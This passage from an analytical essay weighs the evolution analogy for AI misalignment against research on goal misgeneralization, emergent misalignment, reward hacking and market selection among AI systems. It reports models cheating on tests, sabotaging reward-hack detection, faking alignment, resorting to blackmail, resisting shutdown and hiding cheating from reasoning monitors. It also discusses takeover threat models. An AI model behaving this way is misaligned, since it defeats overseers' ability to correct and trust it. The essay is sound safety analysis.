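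Byrnes judged that the AI models of early 2025 lacked the full combination. They could notice a mistake during a conversation but could not permanently correct what they knew. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the transition to AI that can learn this way without limit, which might take a couple of years rather than a single training run.

Some optimists think alignment will carry over to new situations more easily than ability does, because it is easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had absorbed human preferences might likewise apply them to powers that nobody has yet. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI's motives survive repeated upheavals in how it understands the world. Close supervision would help, and developers could provide it, unlike Ev, who was away for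 100,000 years. But Byrnes doubts people will stay involved in every step once AI can make discoveries without them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Pope did not rule out very fast progress. He thought it might accelerate sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to AI research than humans do, or AI systems might gather their own training data far faster than human scientists could. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave time for experiments. He also compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in ability and expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. He was less comfortable with AI choosing its own data, which could gradually shift a model away from human values.

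AI research by AI is now well under way. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that abilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. METR thinks AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the published report leaves out Anthropic's confidential information, which makes up most of the evidence METR found most useful.

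Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that a doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes partly from bigger computers, so to double the overall pace, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

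pace of research = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computers, tripling the speed of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is therefore four to nine times the labour, but later discoveries are harder to make, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. Both estimates are rough, but they are close to each other.

METR also examined OpenAI's published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives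 the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

AI may not be the cause of this acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When the company solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with more computing power than before. This explanation seems at least as plausible as an explosion of research by AI. It would also be an example of what Pope thought AI development lacked, a stock of unused improvements that one change releases. However, the stock was tiny compared with the one in Pope's account of culture, and it came from one company's difficulties with pretraining.

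Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss does not appear in two capability indexes. Abilities had already sped up before that break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason in writing before they answer.

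None of this shows that AI can do research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning included statements that this would inflate the results. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better, but mainly because it had memorised the human method.

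This was only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast. The result is compatible with METR's, because AI can save researchers a lot of work even if they still have to choose ideas and check results. It also resembles the gap that Byrnes described. The models produced plenty of ideas but could not develop them into a real advance, and their reports obscured this failure from anyone who might have built on the work.

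Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop that could make the acceleration self-sustaining. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought. They did less to make him expect runaway progress afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop down.

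These measurements largely replace the analogy with human history for forecasting the pace of AI research. Researchers can observe how AI contributes to the next AI, so they don't have to guess how mirror neurons or the first farmers compare with a training run. Pope was right that a forecast of fast progress doesn't need evidence from evolution, but his expectation that there would be time for experiments looks less reliable than it did in 2023. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that AI must not improve itself without human oversight while so much about alignment remains uncertain.

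The analogy is still relevant to the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind. Our ancestors went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning. AI systems that do AI research instead change how the next model is built, as if early humans had bred cleverer children. Faster research may lead sooner to AI that learns as our ancestors did, but we can't find out what goals such an AI would develop by measuring the pace of research.

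## What experiments on trained AI models show about learned goals

Even before superintelligence exists, researchers can learn something about the goals that training produces by putting a trained model in conditions unlike its training and watching what it pursues. If human evolution is a good guide, the model should remain competent but pursue something that accompanied its reward in training, as people pursue sweetness. Critics doubt, however, that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept any result of such a test as evidence against their view.

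### Whether any result could refute the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that makes correct predictions about existing AI. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. (Models have since broken into real computer systems during tests, though not as part of any such plot.) Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and claimed only afterwards that their theory had allowed for it.

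Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model will sound friendly if developers have repeatedly trained it to, whatever its goal is. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would discredit any good deed. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be a poisoner, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists real misbehaviour by AI models. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test. In an invented scenario, several models chose to let a person die to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated at programming tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT began flattering users after an update, and chatbots have drawn some users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is how one would expect minds with alien drives to behave. Barnett and colleagues answer that all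 of it is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person and people flatter and blackmail one another. They also point out that such behaviour is rare.

Their answer disputes the word "alien" but not the conclusion of the evolution argument, which was only that a trained AI will want something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. Developers did not want a model that blackmails people, whether or not its motives are human-like. Whether the unintended drives are human-like matters more for what a powerful AI would do with the world.

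People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry also reply that evidence can test a forecast only against a rival forecast. Pessimists made risky predictions compared with people who thought AI would remain a passive tool. But compared with people who expect equally capable AI agents that stay harmless, they may predict nothing different until very late. In that case, the likelihood ratio is 1 for everything we observe before then, so the evidence can't favour the optimists either. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help pessimists much, because they then have to rest their whole case on prior odds, the part of the calculation that analogies influence.

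In practice, most people in the dispute do treat present models as evidence. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, complains that they often do it in one direction only. They count the strange outbursts of Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't count the scarcity of such outbursts as a sign that it is easy. The arithmetic of evidence doesn't allow this. Suppose someone gives the theory that alignment is hard a probability of 50 percent, and expects a serious incident this year with a probability of 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. The theory's probability then becomes

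(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67 percent after an incident

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 36 percent after a quiet year

Anyone who would raise their estimate of AI risk after an incident has to lower it if none occurs. How much to lower it depends on how likely incidents are under each theory, and the pessimists could help by stating in advance the probability their theory gives.

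Researchers can now test the part of the argument about what happens to a trained system's goal when conditions change, but not the part about superintelligence. Their first tests used video games.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

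Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the intended one. Moving the coin is a simple case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Many systems simply break down after a distribution shift, and the researchers wanted a way to tell this apart from the pursuit of a wrong goal. They compared how well two explanations fit the path an agent takes. On one explanation the path comes from an agent heading for some goal, and on the other from a mere device whose responses don't serve any. Starting from even odds,

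P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

In a small grid world, a program that reliably went to where the goal used to be scored 0.9999. Another program, which had memorised a sequence of moves and got stuck when it started from a different square, scored 0.07. The method takes too much computation to use on large systems, but it gives the phrase "pursues the wrong goal" a definite meaning without any claim about what the program feels or intends.

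The same team found several versions of the effect. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to collect the pictures of keys in the inventory at the top of the screen.

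The keys resemble sugar more closely than the coin does. They were useful in training, and the agent encountered them more often than it earned a reward, so it had more to learn from. Langosco and colleagues make the comparison with evolution themselves. They expect an agent to learn a stand-in for the intended goal when the stand-in is simpler or appears more often.

One training run can also produce more than one stand-in for the intended goal. In the CoinRun agent, neither the "actor", which chose the moves, nor the "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming, had learned the goal of reaching the coin. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, passing through the spot where the critic's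 estimates were highest.

These results refute the claim that gradient descent instils whatever goal the reward describes, because the CoinRun agent's reward was exactly right. Human history could not refute it. The failure is also easy to mistake for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Coins often lie on the way to somewhere else, so the extra 3.63 points may only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

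But the researchers had deliberately designed the training so that the agent could not learn whether it was meant to find coins or the end of the level, and this ambiguity was easy to remove. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues scattered coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. Sometimes the training has to vary more. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, the agent kept using the corner as its guide until the cheese had been spread over quite a large area.

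Someone reasoning from evolution would have expected the failure, but not that it would be so easy to fix. Natural selection could not add sucralose to a few ancestral meals in advance, but developers can break a misleading correlation once they notice it. This supports MacAskill's view that developers have tools evolution lacked. However, they noticed this correlation because they had created it. The correlation between being honest and seeming honest to the person giving the score is much harder to break, because that person would have to recognise the cases where the two differ.

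### Narrow training that changed a model's whole character

Language models have already learned much more than a network that has only ever played one game. This affects what happens when developers fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on a small collection of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the flaw. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on the same questions.

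Betley and colleagues also changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model did not start misbehaving elsewhere, so the flawed code alone did not cause the misbehaviour. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned to behave everywhere like the sort of assistant that would secretly give users insecure code. In another variation, the model misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

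The story of sugar and contraception gives no reason to expect this result, because it is about an old drive in a new environment, whereas here a small change to one habit spread to unrelated ones. Breeding is a better comparison, because selecting for one trait often changes others too. In a language model, the connection seems to come from human writing, in which people who deceive in one matter often deceive in others. Someone who knew how these models learn from text might have guessed the result, but it surprised the researchers.

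Developers don't normally train models on insecure code, but they do use reinforcement learning, and models often learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing a program's tests might write a command that ends the program early and reports success. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, which studied the effects of learning to reward hack. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked.

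The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned, none of which had earned it any reward. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

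MacDiarmid and colleagues found that one of the most effective remedies was to change the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated at nearly every opportunity, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. A child who learns to bluff at cards, where bluffing is part of the game, doesn't usually conclude that lying is fine in general, and the model may similarly not have generalized from permitted cheating to other bad behavior.

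Natural selection has no counterpart to this remedy, because it can favour a behaviour but can't attach an explanation that changes what else the organism learns from it. The mathematics shared by gradient descent and selection also doesn't determine which of two motives develops when both earn the same score, and in this experiment a few words of instruction made much of the difference.

Barnett and colleagues could cite some of this evidence in support of their view. Like other critics of the evolution comparison, they prefer to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. They say that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. The fine-tuned models also learned from the examples and their setting, much as a person might. But developers get what they intend this way only if they know what their training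 teaches, and nobody designs programming tasks to teach sabotage. The lifetime comparison explains the outcome better than evolution does, but doesn't make it more reassuring.

MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately made cheating easy for the model to discover, so the 12 percent figure does not estimate how often ordinary models attempt sabotage. The study shows that a fault common in ordinary training can lead to much worse behavior, and that developers who know about it can prevent most of the harm.

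### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally penalised these signs in a training run, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

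If those features are a fair measure of how often the model cheated, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones went from

100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

which is about four times as many. On the same assumption, the shortcuts that the model did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent drop must then have come from the model writing less about each shortcut, while a developer who counted the words would have thought that cheating had more than halved. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which makes it likely that the penalty caused the change.

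The penalty applied to the words, so gradient descent made them less likely, while the shortcuts still earned reward. Anyone who understands the training procedure could have predicted this result, so no analogy is needed to explain it.

This result bears on the dispute about testability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly words are weak evidence when developers have trained a model to produce them, and in this case pressure on the words made them measurably worse evidence. The colleague who brought cookies had not been trained in this way to seem generous. Tests of behaviour have a related weakness. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The test results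 are still evidence, but weaker than they would be if the model could not tell a test from real use.

### How well present models follow intended goals

Experiments designed to provoke a failure are a poor guide to how models usually behave. In ordinary use, models have behaved well. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and whose earlier paper compared humans with mesa-optimizers, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, though it is a close call. In the same essay, he explains why he remains very worried about future models. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models came to follow instructions far more reliably from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as the company released models, saw what went wrong and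 corrected it.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when the essay appeared, thinks it helps that models have already learned ideas such as helpfulness and honesty from human writing. Fairly simple training on human ratings produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to situations the developers didn't include in training. Researchers who look inside models often find patterns that match human concepts, though they are more likely to notice and report patterns they understand. The example of human evolution gave no reason to expect any of these findings.

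Carlsmith notes that models have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly in pursuit of goals a person can understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or harmless as they had learned to be, or perhaps simply surviving. Carlsmith knew of no worrying case in which a model rebelled in pursuit of a strange long-term goal of its own, the kind of rebellion pessimists predict, but warned that this could change fast. Some transcripts of models reasoning about how to deceive their testers did strike Carlsmith as the work of an alien mind, and Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the models' motives would turn out to be odd if we really understood them.

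### Safe motives that are not human

In his essay, Carlsmith mainly asks whether that oddness would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange drives will most want a world that is worthless to us, and that a superintelligence will be able to get what it most wants. Carlsmith agrees that nobody should let such an AI optimize the whole future as it wishes, and thinks even slightly flawed values would be dangerous in that role. But he argues that developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI can have quite peculiar motives so long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. An image classifier can likewise be reliable enough for real use even though some doctored pictures that would not fool a person do fool it.

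According to Carlsmith, whether an AI turns on its developers depends on how much it wants the power it could gain (*A*), how much it minds a failed attempt (*F*), how averse it is to the act itself (*I*), and how content it is with the best harmless option (*S*). If *p* is its chance of success, a rough version of the idea is that it rebels when

*pA* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*

Let *A* be 10, *F* 5, *I* 3 and *S* 2. With an even chance of success, the left side is 5 − 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the AI stays obedient. If success is 99 percent certain, the left side rises to 6.85 and the AI rebels. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like the second case, in which an AI can gain power with almost no effort or risk, and one open-ended goal among many is enough to make it rebel. Developers can keep *p* down by limiting what an AI can do. They can also try to raise *I*. If *I* were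 9 instead of 3, the AI would stay obedient even with a 99 percent chance of success.

Carlsmith means an aversion to certain actions rather than to certain results. A person with a strict rule against lying will refuse to lie now even if the refusal leads them to tell five lies later. An AI with a similar rule about obeying instructions would let its developers switch it off, even though it couldn't obey anyone afterwards. Some theorists have argued that very capable minds will abandon such rules because the rules are inconsistent or inefficient. Carlsmith is sceptical, since people with rigid principles get by well enough, and energy or charm helps them more than perfect consistency would.

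Carlsmith does worry about AI that also has to pursue long-term results. Someone who tells an AI to make money without breaking the law has given it a reason to look for loopholes in the law. An AI that must not disable its monitoring might persuade an employee to do it. A more capable AI can find more of these workarounds, and if its motives are unlike any human's, it is harder to guess which ones it will consider permissible. Carlsmith thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of strange minds smarter than us, though he considers it less hopeless than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

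The experiments suggest that both sides have a point about restraint. Current models have enough of it to be useful to millions of people, and developers didn't need to make them human to achieve this. But in the studies by Betley and MacDiarmid, training on a narrow task weakened restraint in unrelated areas. Developers therefore can't assume that *I* will be the same after a round of training as it was before.

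### Christiano's warning about reward

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

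The reasons concern training. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written two months earlier, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can.
2. This could give the agents goals that went along with reward in training, and lead them to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks.
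3. Recent incidents suggest that the danger is more than theoretical.
4. If AI takes over AI research, superintelligence could follow within months, before anyone has a more reliable method of alignment.

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, made a similar point there. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said a system that gives answers people like does not necessarily pursue the goals they intended.

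This argument does not depend on the evolution analogy. The experiments on reward hacking directly support its first half, since models that learned to earn reward by cheating went on to sabotage and concealment. The weakest step is from cheating at a task to seeking lasting power. MacDiarmid's model did harm when someone gave it an opportunity, but it did not carry out a long plan to gain control, and Carlsmith's observation about the lack of strange long-term goals applies here too. Christiano would presumably answer that a model has little to gain from such a plan until it is capable enough to succeed.

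Christiano's estimates have varied. His September statement gives a risk of 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in mid-November, the one-year figure is closer to 10 percent. He told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, whereas the September figures allow for the chance that governments or companies slow it down. Christiano described those earlier numbers as a way to convey how big the problem seems, not as the output of a model, and they are best read that way. They are still much higher than one would expect from someone who took the good behaviour of present models at face value.

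In the interview, Christiano says he expects better scoring and fixing reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving one another. Developers would then have to judge alignment research done by systems that had learned to produce whatever scores well.

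## Natural selection acting among AI systems

Gradient descent shapes one model at a time. Once a model is finished, people decide whether to copy it, adapt it, sell it or retire it, and those decisions are a second kind of selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is natural selection in the literal sense and that it will favour AI systems that serve themselves. The argument doesn't need training to resemble human evolution. It treats AI systems as one more population to which Darwin's theory applies, along with finches and bacteria:

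1. AI systems differ from one another, pass features on to later systems and spread at different rates.
2. Anything that meets these three conditions undergoes natural selection.
3. Competition among companies and among states weakens the safety measures that could override this selection.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
5. Therefore the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

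Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. A cuckoo that leaves its egg in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over a task and puts a person out of work often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well. The definition is so wide that it could cover the spreadsheet programs that replaced clerks. The conclusion is frightening only if it extends to traits such as deceiving people and resisting removal.

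Hendrycks expects competition to produce those traits too. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it does better whenever it could profit from an undetected crime, and other companies copy it or lose business. Human checks cost money, so companies drop them after months without a serious mistake. Later they give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Eventually it may run so much of a power grid or financial system that switching it off would be too disruptive. This can happen without anyone wanting a selfish AI, and careful developers can't prevent it alone if less careful ones outcompete them.

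### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring must inherit the traits that cause those differences. These conditions don't require DNA, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with one built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

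AI systems vary because several companies train large models, and their customers fine-tune them or give them different standing instructions, known as system prompts. Unlike cells, which make occasional errors when they copy DNA, computers can copy a model's weights perfectly, so nearly every new variant exists because someone decided to make it.

AI systems can inherit traits in several ways. A fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned. A model trained from scratch doesn't receive its predecessor's weights, but developers reuse the designs, data and training tasks that worked. Hendrycks considers this sufficient for natural selection, since later systems only have to resemble earlier ones. Developers also borrow from rivals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich argue that so much borrowing mixes the lines of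 descent and leaves less for natural selection to act on. This seems a minor obstacle, since bacteria also swap genes, sometimes across species, and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

Models spread at different rates because companies run many copies of popular ones and withdraw unpopular ones. This selects for a trait only if the trait caused the model's success. Internet Explorer lasted as long as it did partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Similarly, an AI preinstalled on every phone would spread almost regardless of how it behaved.

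The three conditions therefore hold, at least loosely, and Boudry and Friederich accept that they do. But they dispute that selfishness follows from natural selection.

### Breeding and blind selection

Lewontin's conditions also hold on a farm. A farmer who breeds only from the calmest cows gets a calm herd. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the broad one, which includes breeding on a farm, to show that AI systems evolve, but he needs a narrower one, blind selection, in which no intelligent agent does the choosing, to predict that they will be selfish. In the wild, an animal that looks after itself leaves more offspring in almost any circumstances. But people kill dogs that attack them, or prevent those dogs from breeding.

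Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. By this test, present AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that even when AI systems design their own successors, people control which ones multiply by deciding which get computing power.

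One existing technique, the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closer to natural selection in the wild. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version does anything useful. The agents also get better at modifying themselves. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the tests, mostly sets of programming problems, and that these tests largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions.

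Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill. Breeders who don't understand how inheritance works also get surprises, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich grant that the inner workings of AI are similarly obscure, and that its uses are so varied that regulators will struggle to foresee every way it could fail. They deny only that these difficulties make selfishness more likely than other faults.

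Boudry and Friederich's argument is weakest when an AI knows how people choose which systems to keep, because it could hide its selfishness to avoid being discarded. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection can't have made it selfish. That is correct, but the experiments on reward hacking produced a model that pretended to be aligned without any competition between models. Training could produce the first deceptive models, and careless selection could then preserve them. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian, though they admit that the distinction would be "a small consolation" after a catastrophe.

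### What a market selects for

No single person decides which traits AI is selected for, the way a farmer decides what to breed for. Companies, customers and regulators all have a say, and anyone can alter a model whose weights are public. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), argues that this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replied that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred the crops of medieval Europe without any central plan. He thinks that a wide range of tastes makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. This is less reassuring because the tastes overlap. Almost every company, for example, wants AI that costs less to run, which pushes development in the same direction everywhere.

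Competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But customers can respond this way only if they notice the fault and know which company is responsible, as they do after an air disaster.

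In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested what two simple markets would select for. Each run began with 20 agents that had to do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt. The first market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the second charged them 1 unit for every token, or piece of text, they wrote. Nobody told the agents the rules or how they had done, so they couldn't scheme.

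In the first round, agents got 37 percent of answers right and used about 310 tokens each. Their average result was therefore

100 − 0.63 × 500 = −215 in the first market

100 − 309 = −209 in the second

and at that rate an agent would go bankrupt in its fifth round. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94 percent in the first market and fallen to 10 percent in the second, where agents now used only 160 tokens. The surviving prompts in the second market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". That market put no price on accuracy at all. But Claude is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers was also selection for wrong ones, just as selection for deep beaks can lengthen them.

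Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. This may have been chance, or Claude may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewords them. Selection may therefore explain only part of the rise to 94 percent. It does explain the collapse in the other market, which ran opposite to this tendency.

The silent calculators were useless rather than power-hungry, and a customer who checked their answers would have stopped paying. The researchers also controlled which agents reproduced, so Boudry and Friederich could call this domestication with a badly chosen goal. The experiment still shows that people can have full control over reproduction and not get the traits they want. Pilgrim and colleagues describe other experiments with mixed results. In one, cooperation increased over ten generations among agents based on Claude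 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those based on GPT-4o. In another, agents that bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts that way.

### The assistant that users like best

Suppose two AI assistants start with equal numbers of users, and each month some users switch to the one they like better. One assistant flatters its users in 10 percent of conversations and the other in 30 percent. Over a month, the one that flatters more gains 10 percent in users and the other loses 10 percent.

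Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in any evolving population:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, how often an assistant flatters, *w* is the assistant's growth, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which depends on how much growth and the trait vary together. In the example it is 0.01, so selection alone raises the average user's exposure to flattery from 20 to 21 percent. The second term is the average change between each assistant and its successor, weighted by growth. If both companies train their next versions to flatter in 5 percentage points fewer conversations, this term is −0.05, and the two terms together lower the average to 16 percent.

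Developers can therefore override their users' preferences. Hendrycks worries that a company that does so alone will lose users to competitors that don't.

Whether the market also selects for usefulness depends on whether users can tell how good an answer was. They can judge a recipe by dinner time, but they may not know for years whether advice about a business plan was sound, and in the meantime the assistant that praised the plan seems better. The same market could therefore favour useful answers about recipes and flattering ones about business plans. Pilgrim and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for human approval produced flattery at the expense of accuracy, and a study in which agents trained to compete for an audience's approval behaved more harmfully.

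An assistant can also gain from being hard to leave. In the long run, its number of users settles at

new users per month / share of users who leave per month

An assistant that attracts 1,000 new users a month and loses 10 percent of its users each month levels off at 10,000 users. Another that attracts only 600 a month, but makes users so attached that just 5 percent leave each month, levels off at 12,000. The second assistant's company will hesitate to retire it, and its users may protest if the company tries.

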